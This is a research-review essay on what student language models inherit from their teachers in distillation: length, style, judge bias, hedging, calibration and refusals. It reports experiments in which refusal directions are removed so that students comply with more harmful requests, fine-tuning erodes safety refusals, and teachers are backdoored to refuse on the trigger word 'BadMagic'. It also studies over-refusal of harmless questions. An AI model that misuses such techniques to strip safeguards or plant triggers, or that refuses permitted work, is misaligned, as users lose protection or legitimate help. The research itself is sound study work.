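A matched-author comparison could show whether "Certainly!" carries over from the reference author. If a student trained on Claude's answers and one trained on DeepSeek-V3's both used it in half their answers, the transfer would be close to zero. Chang and colleagues trained students on references by different authors, but compared only their benchmark scores.

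### What students pick up from a teacher's text

Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024), in *LLM See, LLM Do*, ran an early matched-author comparison with SFT. Llama-2-7B and Mixtral each answered 52,000 general instructions. The team trained three students, Llama-2-7B, Mixtral and Llama-2-13B, on each set of answers, then profiled them with more than 26 measures. These cover features of the text, social bias, toxicity and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

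They called the resulting changes passive inheritance, because nobody had picked the answers for these traits. They also tried picking answers deliberately to steer a student. The largest changes were in length, which more than doubled in one case. The table shows average length and one index of readability, the number of long words per sentence, for answers to 100 test questions. The transfer values follow from these averages.

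| Student | Before training | Trained on Llama-2-7B | Trained on Mixtral | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Length in tokens* | | | | |
| Llama-2-7B | 197 | 191 | 330 | −2.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 199 | 257 | 285 | −0.6 |
| Mixtral | 148 | 346 | 134 | 4.4 |
| *Long words per sentence* | | | | |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.2 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4.9 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 0.9 |
| Mixtral | 6.3 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 1.3 |

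The students did not adopt their authors' answer length. Mixtral wrote the shorter training answers, at 148 tokens, but Llama-2-7B wrote 330 tokens after training on them. Both models stayed close to their old lengths after training on their own answers, but after training on each other's, they wrote far longer answers, longer than either author's. Perhaps some students stopped less reliably after training on unfamiliar text and ran on toward the 512-token limit.

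Readability did follow the author. Mixtral used more long words per sentence than Llama-2-7B, and all three students used more of them when Mixtral was the author. A second readability index, Gunning-Fog, gives transfers of 1.2, 1.4 and 1.9. Shimabucoro and colleagues call the changes in readability fairly small, at around 8%. They are much smaller than the changes in length, but the size of a change doesn't show whether the author caused it.

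Lexical diversity, a measure of how varied a text's vocabulary is, rose by up to 16%, which also looks more like an effect of training than of the author. The largest rise was in Mixtral after training on its own answers, so another author can't have caused it. The two authors were also nearly equal on this measure, so there was little difference to pass on.

Shimabucoro and colleagues measured toxicity by giving each model 300 prompts likely to provoke toxic answers, collecting 25 responses to each prompt and scoring the worst one. The average score rose in five of the six students. Mixtral went from 65 to 87 after training on answers by Llama-2-7B, which scored only 72. The researchers point to earlier work suggesting that ordinary fine-tuning makes models forget some of their safety training.

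Wu, Xiao and colleagues give a clearer picture of length in a more recent paper, *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026). They used SFT to train copies of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same questions about long documents. The references came from three much larger models and included each model's reasoning as well as its final answer. The table gives median lengths in tokens on a separate test.

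| Author | Author's reasoning | Student's reasoning | Author's answer | Student's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 2,821 | 2,936 | 1,284 | 1,554 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,764 | 4,109 | 1,195 | 1,128 |
| Qwen3.8 | 7,850 | 7,626 | 1,422 | 1,492 |

Before training, the student's medians were 3,026 tokens of reasoning and 856 tokens of answer.

Reasoning length carried over almost completely. Transfer was (7,626 − 2,936) / (7,850 − 2,821) = 0.93 between Qwen3.8 and GLM-5.2, and 0.86 between Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3.

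The transfer ratio means very little when two authors write answers of similar length, because small chance differences in training can outweigh the difference between the authors. Kimi K3's and GLM-5.2's answers differ by only 89 tokens and their students' by 426, which gives a transfer of 4.8. Between Qwen3.8 and GLM-5.2, transfer is −0.45. All three students started out writing shorter answers than their authors, and their answers grew longer with training. But without a neutral author for comparison, we can't tell how much of that increase came from the authors and how much from training on this kind of question.

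The students picked up the length of their author's reasoning more readily than its quality. Kimi K3 solved 27.0% of the test tasks, the most of the three authors, but its student solved only 19.7%, the fewest of the three students. Qwen3.8 solved 23.9% and its student 22.8%.

One task shows how a student can do worse when it copies an author's brevity without the matching skill. The model plays a grumpy neighbor who helps install a doorbell and must gruffly brush off anything personal. The user has lost a screw and asks if the neighbor has one at his house. Both authors, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, passed. Kimi K3's student reasoned for 155 tokens and missed that the question was partly personal. Qwen3.8's student went through the rules one by one, using 408 tokens, and noticed that it was.

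Style can also carry over when the teacher only scores the student's text. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) compared a student trained by on-policy distillation with two fixed models: its teacher, Qwen3-4B, and a Qwen3-8B model trained by GRPO. The comparison covered five categories of style in the models' answers to competition mathematics problems. In all five, the student was closer to the GRPO model after 30 updates but closer to its teacher after 150. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports that distilled students can even reproduce their teacher's grammatical patterns.

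### Students as judges

Developers often use language models to judge other models' answers, so it matters which answers a student prefers as well as how it writes. Shimabucoro and colleagues had their SFT students choose between pairs of answers. Mixtral picked answers by Mixtral-based models 59.8% of the time after training on its own text and 55.4% after training on Llama-2-7B's. Llama-2-7B picked them 54.9% of the time after training on Mixtral's text and 52.3% after training on its own.

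The author therefore shifted the student's preferences by about 3 to 4 percentage points, even though the training data contained ordinary answers and no judgments. Llama-2-7B also chose the longer answer more often after training on Mixtral's text than on its own (64% against 52%). Still, Shimabucoro and colleagues found that the choice of student model mattered more than whose text it was trained on.

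The author's effect can be larger when the student trains specifically to judge. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 write verdicts and explanations for the same pairs of answers. They used SFT to train one copy of Mistral-7B on each teacher's judgments. They tested both copies on pairs in which GPT-4 had written the worse answer by following prompts meant to produce bad answers.

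GPT-4's student wrongly preferred the GPT-4 answer in 81.8% of these pairs, and GPT-3.5's student did so in 73.1%. With a second set of training data, the rates were 74.7% and 68.6%. GPT-4's student agreed with people slightly more often on ordinary comparisons, so its higher error rate here isn't explained by being a worse judge overall. But GPT-3.5's student also preferred GPT-4's bad answers most of the time, so having GPT-4 as a teacher accounts for only a small part of these errors.

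Liu and colleagues then kept only the training examples where both teachers agreed on the verdict, so that the students' data differed only in the explanations. The gap was still 5.0 points with one dataset and 7.3 with the other. A teacher can apparently pass its preferences to a student through its explanations. In the examples the researchers examined, GPT-4's explanations emphasized citations and depth of reasoning, which are typical of GPT-4's own answers.

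Training can also change how much a judge favors its own writing. Schaffelder and Gatt found that SFT reduced this bias in Llama models, most when people wrote the references and least when a single model, also a Llama, wrote them all.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) deals with the reverse bias, in which a judge favors students trained on the judge's own answers. This bias can also distort matched-author comparisons. If Claude wrote one set of references, Claude shouldn't judge which student has the more pleasant tone.

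### How length enters a reward

When BLEU is the reward, the length of the reference answer directly affects the score, because BLEU penalizes answers shorter than the reference. In the Chatbot Arena test by Chang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers scored against them, and Claude's were 1.6 times.

Suppose a student writes one answer of 100 words and another of 120. Against a reference of 450 words, BLEU's brevity penalty multiplies their scores by 0.03 and 0.06. Against a reference of 160 words, it multiplies them by 0.55 and 0.72. The extra 20 words more than double the factor in the first case but raise it by only about 30% in the second. With very long references, a student can therefore raise its BLEU score largely by writing more. Once an answer is longer than the reference, the penalty disappears, but additional words that don't match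 the reference lower the precision, so BLEU favors answers close to the author's length.

This pull also makes BLEU a less reliable measure of quality. Across the models that wrote references, Chang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.78 between the gap in length and how often BLEU agreed with people's preferences. In the training experiments, Gemini's references averaged about 670 tokens, while the student could write at most 512. That may partly explain why Gemini's student barely improved.

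Chang and colleagues also compared the length and formatting of answers from students trained in different ways on the *Tulu 3* references. An answer counts as using Markdown if it contains at least one element such as a heading, bold text or a code block.

| Student | Tokens: SFT | Tokens: BLEU | Tokens: reward model | Markdown: SFT | Markdown: BLEU | Markdown: reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
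| Qwen2.5-7B | 947 | 686 | 554 | 48% | 71% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1,260 | 922 | 701 | 58% | 71% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 675 | 578 | 764 | 42% | 62% | 91% |

Chang and colleagues removed every reference longer than 512 tokens, but the SFT students' answers were longer than that on average. Their length therefore doesn't show that SFT passed on the authors' wordiness. Part of the extra length was repetition, which was highest after SFT for the two Qwen models.

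The ranking by length also depends on the questions. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers averaged 258 tokens after SFT, fewer than after training with BLEU (320) or the reward model (336). To tell what these models learned from the reference authors, we would need those authors' own answers to the test questions.

The formatting results are more regular. For all three students, markdown was least common after SFT, most common after training with the reward model, and in between with BLEU. The reward model learned from human judgments and may favor formatted answers. BLEU counts headings and similar marks when measuring overlap with the references, so plainly formatted references could have limited the use of markdown. In that case, the reference authors would have influenced formatting through the reward, but testing this would take references from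 two authors who format differently.

A reward can also undo what a student has learned about length from its author. After SFT on Qwen3.8's references, Wu and colleagues' student gave answers with a median length of 1,492 tokens, close to Qwen3.8's 1,422. They then trained it further with a reward for the share of rubric criteria its answers met, with no comparison to Qwen3.8's answers, and the median rose to 2,569 tokens. Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, but the student also became slightly more likely to break the rules against making things up. When the team added a penalty for long reasoning, the median fell to 1,754 tokens, and the share of tasks solved fell from 24.6% to 20.9%, below the 22.8% that the student had reached with SFT alone.

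## Does hedging carry over?

Hedging is partly a matter of style, and a student model can learn the words as easily as it learns to use bullet points. But a hedge also means that the answer may be wrong, and the student may get different questions wrong than the author does.

### Doubt, calibration and spread

Researchers can easily measure how often a model hedges by counting words such as "probably". Measuring calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, takes more work. Researchers usually ask the model to state its confidence as a number, group answers with similar confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error (ECE). If a model states 90% confidence in 100 answers and gets 60 right, its ECE is 0.3. Spread is how much a model's answers vary when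 it gets the same question many times.

How often a model hedges, how useful its hedges are, and how much its answers vary between attempts can change separately. A model that adds "probably" to every answer hedges often but doesn't help the reader decide which answers to check. A model that dates a bridge to 1890 in half its attempts and 1875 in the other half gives widely varying answers, yet it may give both years without hedging.

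### Why a copied hedge can be empty

Suppose an author answers 100 questions, hedging exactly when it doesn't know the answer. A model trained to imitate those answers learns to hedge on the same questions, even though it knows different things.

| Questions (invented numbers) | Wording of both models | Author right | Student right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 that the author knows | plain | 80 | 40 |
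| 20 that the author doesn't know | hedged | 0 | 10 |

Both models hedge 20% of the time, so a count of hedges would show perfect transfer. But the author's hedges distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, while the student's do not, because its plain and hedged answers are both right half the time. The student states 40 wrong answers plainly and hedges on 10 that it got right.

Real students and authors overlap more than this in what they know, since obscure questions are hard for everyone. If the student knew 48 of the first 80 answers and 2 of the other 20, its plain answers would be right 60% of the time and its hedged ones 10%. The hedges would then be a useful warning, but the student would still give 32 wrong answers without hedging.

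Trainers can avoid this problem by basing the hedges on what the student knows. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes R-tuning, which first checks which training questions the model already answers correctly. SFT then teaches the model to express certainty on those and doubt on the rest. In the first example, the student would learn to hedge on its own 50 gaps instead of the author's 20.

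### Changing only the stated confidence

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to test how much the source of the confidence matters. They had Qwen3-14B answer trivia questions and state its confidence from 1 to 100. Then they overwrote the confidence numbers and fine-tuned the base version of the model on 10,000 of the edited answers.

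Some of the new confidence numbers came from a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations just before it answers to estimate the chance that the answer is right. In one case, the model wrongly named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The probe estimated 66, so the student trained on "York, 66".

| Confidence in the training answers | ECE on similar questions | ECE on other question sets |
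|---|---|---|
| No training (original model) | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| The model's own stated confidence | 0.159 | 0.522 |
| Share of its attempts that were correct | 0.093 | 0.227 |
| Share of its attempts that agreed | 0.063 | 0.236 |
| The probe's estimate | 0.024 | 0.113 |

The four students were about equally accurate and differed mainly in the confidence they stated. For the last three rows, training put extra weight on the confidence number, but the probe's student still reached 0.129 on the other question sets without that weight. The experiment is close to a matched-author comparison for confidence, and it showed strong transfer, since the student trained on the model's own overconfident numbers stayed overconfident.

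The third row is the most surprising because the share of correct attempts estimated the model's accuracy on the training questions better than the probe did, yet produced a worse student. Xi and colleagues suspect that the probe's estimates depend on information inside the model, so the student can learn the pattern and apply it to new questions. They suspect it can only memorize whatever doesn't depend on that information, question by question. If they are right, an outside author's hedges should be even harder to learn from, because they depend on what the author knows. Xi and colleagues didn't test outside authors, and they studied numbers rather than words like "probably".

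Even the probe missed some errors. When the model gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question regardless of the order of the options, confidence from every source stayed between 0.65 and 0.89.

### Does distillation narrow the range of answers?

Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, trace three sources of randomness. The teacher may answer the same question differently each time, students may start from different weights, and a trained student samples its own answers. Cui and Pei also distinguish the spread of one student's answers from the differences between separately trained students. In linear regression, they prove that the differences between students grow in proportion to the variance of the teacher's noise.

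The language models were small and old, with GPT-2 as the teacher and DistilGPT2 as the student, and the students were trained directly on the teacher's answers to biomedical questions. When ten students were each trained on one sampled answer per question, their answers covered a narrower range than the teacher's. If a teacher answers yes and no equally often, a single sample includes only one of those answers. SFT can reproduce a 70/30 split between authors, as in the earlier example, only if the student is trained on many references on the same issue.

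But in a second experiment, Cui and Pei trained 20 students on the same teacher answers from the same starting weights, and each student's spread was slightly wider than the teacher's rather than narrower. They call the difference negligible and note that their proof of narrowing doesn't cover fixed teacher answers. Still, a student isn't affected by whether other students were trained on the same answers, so it remains unclear whether distillation narrows or widens the spread.

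A developer can also collect several teacher answers to each question. In regression, averaging k answers divides the variance of the noise by k. For the language models, using five answers instead of one raised the students' average similarity to the correct answers from 0.319 to 0.353. Averaging the answers and weighting teacher and student according to how much each varies together raised it to 0.365.

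Training on five answers per question also helped students vary on the same questions as the teacher. The R² between the two patterns of variation (1 would be a perfect match) rose from 0.071 to between 0.138 and 0.152. But a student fine-tuned on the dataset's own answers, without the teacher, reached 0.151, so there is little sign that students learned from the teacher where to be unsure, even with five answers. Separately trained students did not become more alike either. The variance between them was 0.015 with one answer and 0.017 with five.

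### Teachers that have seen the solution

In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that is also given extra information, such as a correct solution. The student writes an answer, and the copy scores each token. Suppose the student solves a type of problem 40% of the time, and the copy solves it 95% of the time because it has the solution. If the answer ends with a statement of confidence, the copy will favor a number near 95%, and the student learns to state that confidence even though it solves only 40% of these problems without the solution.

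*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested two such methods on two models and two kinds of task. Its figures show that average stated confidence rose in all eight comparisons, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them narrowed each time. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, one method raised confidence from 0.897 to 0.972 and accuracy from 0.31 to 0.49. The paper nevertheless describes the rise in confidence as worsening overconfidence.

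Confidence can become less informative even as the gap shrinks. On tasks that require software tools, the same method brought Qwen's average confidence to 0.996. A correct answer then had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one in only 8.5% of pairs, down from 39.6%, because Qwen expressed near-certainty in nearly all its answers.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the confidence in the training text with the student's own success rate over several attempts. On the tool tasks, average confidence fell to 0.699, within one percentage point of accuracy, and accuracy didn't drop. The expected calibration error (ECE) was still 0.228, which is possible because overconfident and underconfident answers cancel out in an average.

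A teacher that has seen the solution can also lead the student to express less doubt in its reasoning. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted how often a 7-billion-parameter model used ten words, such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps", in its answers to 100 mathematics problems. The model used them an average of 182.5 times per answer without the solution and 8.8 times when shown the full solution. Much of the drop came from shorter answers, but the rate also fell, from about 14 to 5 per thousand tokens.

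Kim and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on 800 unaided answers and another on 800 solution-guided answers. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the original model scored 54.8%, the copy trained on unaided answers scored 51.0%, and the copy trained on solution-guided answers scored 20.2%. Every training answer was correct, so wrong facts can't explain the drop, but the guided answers were also about one-sixth as long.

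Two other experiments come closer to isolating the effect of expressing doubt. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) used SFT to train five models on their own correct answers, which they had written without seeing a solution and under an instruction not to express doubt. Scores on AIME 2024 fell for all five, from 80.0% to 43.3% for the strongest. Kim and colleagues instead penalized the ten doubt words during GRPO. Answers became shorter and scores fell, though less than under self-distillation.

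Losing these words isn't always harmful. Kim and colleagues point to earlier results in which self-distillation shortened answers and raised scores on chemistry questions of only six main types. In their own experiments, self-distillation also worked well with up to 128 training problems but fell behind GRPO at 512. They conclude that voicing doubt matters most when a model faces varied or unfamiliar problems. If they are right, a model that stops voicing doubt also loses some of its ability to solve such problems.

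On-policy distillation doesn't have to increase confidence. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a modified training objective produced lower calibration error on mathematics problems than the standard one, and that a teacher's corrections can reduce excessive confidence. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, a study of text classifiers, that overconfident teachers pass on their overconfidence, and they propose correcting the teacher before distillation.

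Much less is known about agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Lin and colleagues define the "calibration-transfer gap" as how wrong a confidence estimate that is accurate for the teacher can become when applied to the student's work. For instance, a 90% estimate of success halfway through booking a trip may be right for a teacher that would notice and fix a wrong date, but far too high for a student that wouldn't. Small errors also lead the student into situations that the teacher rarely meets. On-policy distillation might shrink the gap because it trains the student on situations the student itself gets into, but Lin and colleagues found no test of this in the literature they reviewed.

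### Annotators and judges who dislike doubt

Hedges can also disappear because the people or models choosing between answers prefer ones without them. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined four preference datasets used to train an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and annotators picked hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones in direct comparisons. Emphatic certainty was also slightly more common in rejected texts.

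The difference is small, and it may not reflect a dislike of hedging itself, because writers hedge more when they are unsure and hedged answers are therefore probably wrong more often. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate test of the reward model. They gave it questions about capital cities with openings, such as "I think it's", that differed only in how sure they sounded. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatically certain ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

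They also found that GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 models trained on human preferences expressed certainty more often than doubt, while earlier versions of the same models did the reverse. This matters because users treat an unhedged answer as a confident one. In an experiment, 25 participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

The models and data in that study date from 2023 or earlier. Later evidence suggests that model judges have a similar bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every judge it tested gave lower scores to answers that expressed confidence or doubt, with a larger drop for doubt. One of the judges was GPT-4o, the model that rated answers for *Tulu 3*'s preference pairs.

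### What each reward would do to a hedge

None of these experiments rewarded models for closeness to a written reference, so the effect of such rewards on hedging has to be inferred from the reward formulas.

Under a word-overlap reward, a hedge scores higher when the author hedged, whether or not the student's answer is right. Suppose an author hedges on 30% of questions about drug interactions, and nothing in the question shows which ones. SFT would teach the student to hedge 30% of the time. A reward for matching favors the more common choice, as it does when authors disagree, so it would push hedging toward zero. If the author hedged on 70% of the questions, it would push hedging toward 100%. It should also make the student's answers less varied. Embedding rewards probably have similar but weaker effects, since a single "probably" hardly changes the score.

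Some rewards depend on how probable the student's reasoning makes the reference answer. If that answer is a flat statement, reasoning that ends in doubt will usually make it less probable and so receive a lower reward. The student should then learn to settle its doubts before answering, even when it is guessing and the author knew the answer. Doubt earlier in the reasoning doesn't lower the reward if the reasoning still leads to the reference. The nearest evidence is from Kim and colleagues' GRPO runs, which rewarded correct answers, not the author's wording. Doubt words became slightly more common in one reasoning model and less common in another.

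A judge model would probably penalize hedges unless its instructions or rubric called for caution. DPO on preference data like that of Zhou and colleagues should also reduce hedging, since the rejected answers contain more hedges.

In ordinary on-policy distillation, the teacher hasn't seen the solution but has learned more than the student. Suppose the student is unsure when a bridge opened and writes "It was probably built in 1890". A teacher that has learned the date gives "probably" a low probability, so training discourages the word. It also discourages "1890", but the student may not learn the right year from one correction. The student could then lose its hedges fastest on the questions that the teacher answers more reliably, which are the ones where it most needs them.

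## Do refusals and caution carry over?

A refusal leaves the user without an answer, so refusing too often or too rarely causes more trouble than saying "probably" too much. Training can change a student's refusals in three ways. The student may copy refusals in the references. It may lose refusals it already had, because the references contain none. Or its caution may shift toward the author's, even though none of the references deals with anything dangerous. Copying and shifting depend on the author, but a student can lose refusals whoever wrote the references.

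If developers delete refusals from the references, the student has none to copy and is more likely to lose its own habit of refusing. When Chang and colleagues left out the questions that any reference model had declined, they dropped only 11 of 900 from their test of BLEU, but those were the ones where an author's caution would have shown. Such a filter removes a question if even one model declines it, so adding one cautious model to a pool of authors can remove risky topics from every author's references.

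Counting refusals isn't enough to tell what happened. A student can refuse more because it has become more reluctant in general or because it recognizes harmful requests better. Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, separate the two in a theoretical model. If R is the share of ordinary requests that a model answers and S the share of harmful ones that it refuses, its ability to tell them apart is

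K = logit(R) + logit(S), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Its general reluctance is proportional to logit(S) − logit(R). A model that answers 95% of ordinary requests and refuses 80% of harmful ones has K = 2.9 + 1.4 = 4.3. If only its reluctance increases, it might refuse 89% of harmful requests but answer just 90% of ordinary ones, and K stays at 4.3. In this mathematical model, a teacher shifts both K and general reluctance in its student. Du and colleagues checked the formula for K against data from a model with an adjustable refusal threshold, but ran no distillation experiment.

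### Copied refusals

A student model can copy refusals without learning when to refuse. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train a 1.7-billion-parameter student on general questions and answers, plus a few examples where the right choice was to decline. Each of these few examples described two people, asked something about them that the description didn't answer, and offered "unknown" as one of three options.

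Rath then gave the student science questions with "Cannot be determined" as an extra option, although every question had an answer. The original model chose that option 14% of the time. The student chose it 63% of the time when 1% of its training examples were refusals, and 95% of the time when 7% were. Without the extra option, the student answered about as accurately as before.

The student had learned to decline whenever the list included a way to decline. Pairing each open question with a nearly identical answerable one lowered the figure to 36%, but the student still declined nearly all the answerable questions about people. DPO with "unknown" as the preferred answer produced the same habit. Varying the format of the refusals prevented it.

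*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that students became less safe after training on a teacher's safe answers, even though the training was meant to make them safer.

In on-policy distillation, whether the student becomes more or less cautious depends on whether the teacher refuses more than the student does. Changing the prompt template, the fixed text around each request, can reverse which model refuses more. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) gives an example with two Gemma-3 models. With one template, the student refused 10% of harmless requests and the teacher 32%. With another, the student refused 19.5% and the teacher 12%. Matching the same teacher would make the student more cautious with the first template and less cautious with the second.

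A student can also learn some of its teacher's refusals and not others. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) built teachers that refuse almost everything by adding what researchers call the refusal direction to a model's internal activations. This direction is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. One of these teachers, asked for an easy way to clean a showerhead, replied that doing so was unsafe.

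The student was the same model without the added direction. It wrote its own responses to 100 harmful requests, and the teacher scored them only on 50 tokens typical of refusals, such as "illegal" and "harmful".

| Student | Complied with harmful requests: before | After | Refused harmless requests: before | After | Teacher refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% | 0.9% | 2.2% | 4.0% | 98% |
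| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 2.7% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 100% |

The two Qwen students took on roughly 70% of the teacher's extra caution about harmful requests and less than 2% of its extra caution about harmless ones. Qwen2.5-7B's refusals of harmless requests still doubled, but only from 11 to 22 out of 805. The Llama students are weaker evidence because they changed much less on harmful requests too.

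The most likely reason is that training included no harmless requests, so the student never got the teacher's scores on any. Limiting the scores to 50 tokens may also have contributed. Li and colleagues also trained students without that limit, but compared them on mathematics and coding, not on refusals of harmless requests.

### Lost refusals

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained three small assistants on Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions with answers written by people. Half of the loss came from those answers and half from matching the probabilities of a larger model from the same family. They trained with and without chat markers, the special tokens that show where the user's and the assistant's turns begin. The main tests used the markers, as a deployed chatbot would.

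The table shows how often two of the students complied with harmful requests, each on the test where it changed most.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B (HarmBench) | Gemma-2-2B (SORRY-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 16.0% |
| Distillation, markers for student and teacher | 39.8% | 51.4% |
| Distillation, markers for student only | 13.4% | 18.3% |
| Distillation, markers for teacher only | 11.4% | 16.9% |
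| Distillation, no markers | 29.8% | 19.2% |
| SFT without a teacher, markers | 22.5% | 53.2% |
| SFT without a teacher, no markers | 12.2% | 28.7% |

Gemma lost as many refusals after SFT on human-written answers as after distillation, so its teacher can't be the main cause. The same was true of the third student, Qwen2.5-3B. Llama lost more refusals after distillation, but all the Llama runs used the same teacher, so we can't tell whether the teacher's behavior or the distillation method caused the extra loss. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, no distilled student complied more than 6% of the time.

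Budathoki and colleagues suspect that a model's refusals are tied to the chat markers, and that harmless training conversations in the same format weaken the link. The models' internals fit this explanation. After distillation with markers, Gemma's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to the original, compared with 0.99 after distillation without them.

They also conclude that the student's template matters most, but their results don't clearly support this. Markers on the student's side alone did little damage. The largest distillation losses came when both models had markers, and Llama also lost many refusals when neither model had them. Perhaps a mismatch just makes the teacher's probabilities harder to learn from.

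Rath measured how much the choice of author adds to such losses. Gemma-2-2B originally declined 77% of the open questions about two people. After training on Gemma-2-9B's answers to general questions, it named one of the two people in 10–15% of the cases where it had declined before. After training on answers from the Alpaca collection, it did so in 6–10%. Rath calls the Alpaca answers human-written, but an OpenAI model wrote most of them, so the comparison is closer to one between two model authors. The choice of author accounts for only a few percentage points.

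Some apparent losses of refusals are due to chance. When Rath ran an untrained OLMo-2-1B twice with different random seeds, 27% of its refusals in one run became stereotyped answers in the other.

It is hard to sort out the causes afterwards in publicly released models. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared ordinary assistants with reasoning models that developers had made by distillation, SFT on written-out reasoning, or GRPO.

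| Measure | Ordinary assistants | Distillation | SFT on reasoning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmless ethics questions | 0.5% | 32.0% | 82.7% | 15.8% |
| Refused questions about events after their training data ended | 24.5% | 8.2% | 77.4% | 16.7% |
| Average toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 20.3% | 41.9% | 31.4% |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 10.5% | 4.5% | 14.4% |

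The distilled models refused far more harmless ethics questions, but they also tried more often to answer questions about events they couldn't know about. Their safety score on a set of adversarial harmful requests fell from 80% to 20%. But when the prompt included examples that encouraged leaking personal data, they leaked it 49.7% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the ordinary assistants.

The distillation column is not a reliable measure of the teacher's caution. DeepSeek started its smaller distilled models from base models, not from the assistants in the first column, so some of the "lost" refusals may never have existed. At least one model in the SFT column, s1.1, also learned from text by DeepSeek-R1, the teacher of the distilled models, so models trained on the same author's text can evidently differ greatly in caution.

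*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that the first sentence of a distilled model's reasoning largely determined whether it refused. The same opening sentences led to broadly similar outcomes in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one based on Llama and the other on Qwen. They may have inherited this similarity from DeepSeek-R1, but the comparison covers only one request and includes no model distilled from a different teacher.

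### Caution that shifts on harmless data

A matched-author comparison can show whether such a shift comes from the author if the training data contain no harmful requests or refusals. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, ran one with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They subtracted the refusal direction from each teacher's activations at five strengths, and stronger subtraction made the teacher refuse less. Each version of the teacher answered the same harmless questions, drawn from a pool of 1,000. They then used SFT to train a separate student from the same model family on each set of answers, and a control student on the unmodified teacher's answers.

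GPT-4.1 then judged how often each model complied with 100 harmful requests. Transfer is the same ratio as before, with the control student as the comparison.

| Strength of suppression | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | Transfer | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 4% | 6% | – | 1% | 2% | – |
| 0.10 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
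| 0.15 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |

Control students trained on the unmodified teacher's harmless answers were only one or two points more compliant than that teacher, so training on harmless answers alone caused little loss of refusals. The rest of the rise in compliance, up to 54 points for Qwen, depended on which version of the teacher had written the answers.

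The Llama student barely changed until its teacher complied with almost every request, while the Qwen student changed steadily. König and colleagues think Llama's safety training may resist small pushes better than Qwen's. There was one student per setting and only 100 test requests, so the exact shape of either curve is uncertain. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's test outputs were garbled. The 0.20 row, with 1% garbled, is more reliable for that model.

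König and colleagues call this subliminal learning, in which a trait passes through data unrelated to it, but the answers may have been partly related to the trait. A teacher with weaker refusals might also give fewer warnings when it explains how to use a ladder, and a student could learn from that in the ordinary way. König and colleagues didn't report whether the answers differed in such respects, or test whether pushing the activations in a random direction would do similar damage. *Imprinting* limits the overlap between the answers and the trait by having harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers answer only science questions.

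### Broad tendencies and narrow rules

Other experiments found almost no transfer of refusals through a teacher's text. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teachers to refuse whenever a prompt contained a trigger, such as the made-up word "BadMagic", and to behave normally otherwise. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of prompts containing the trigger.

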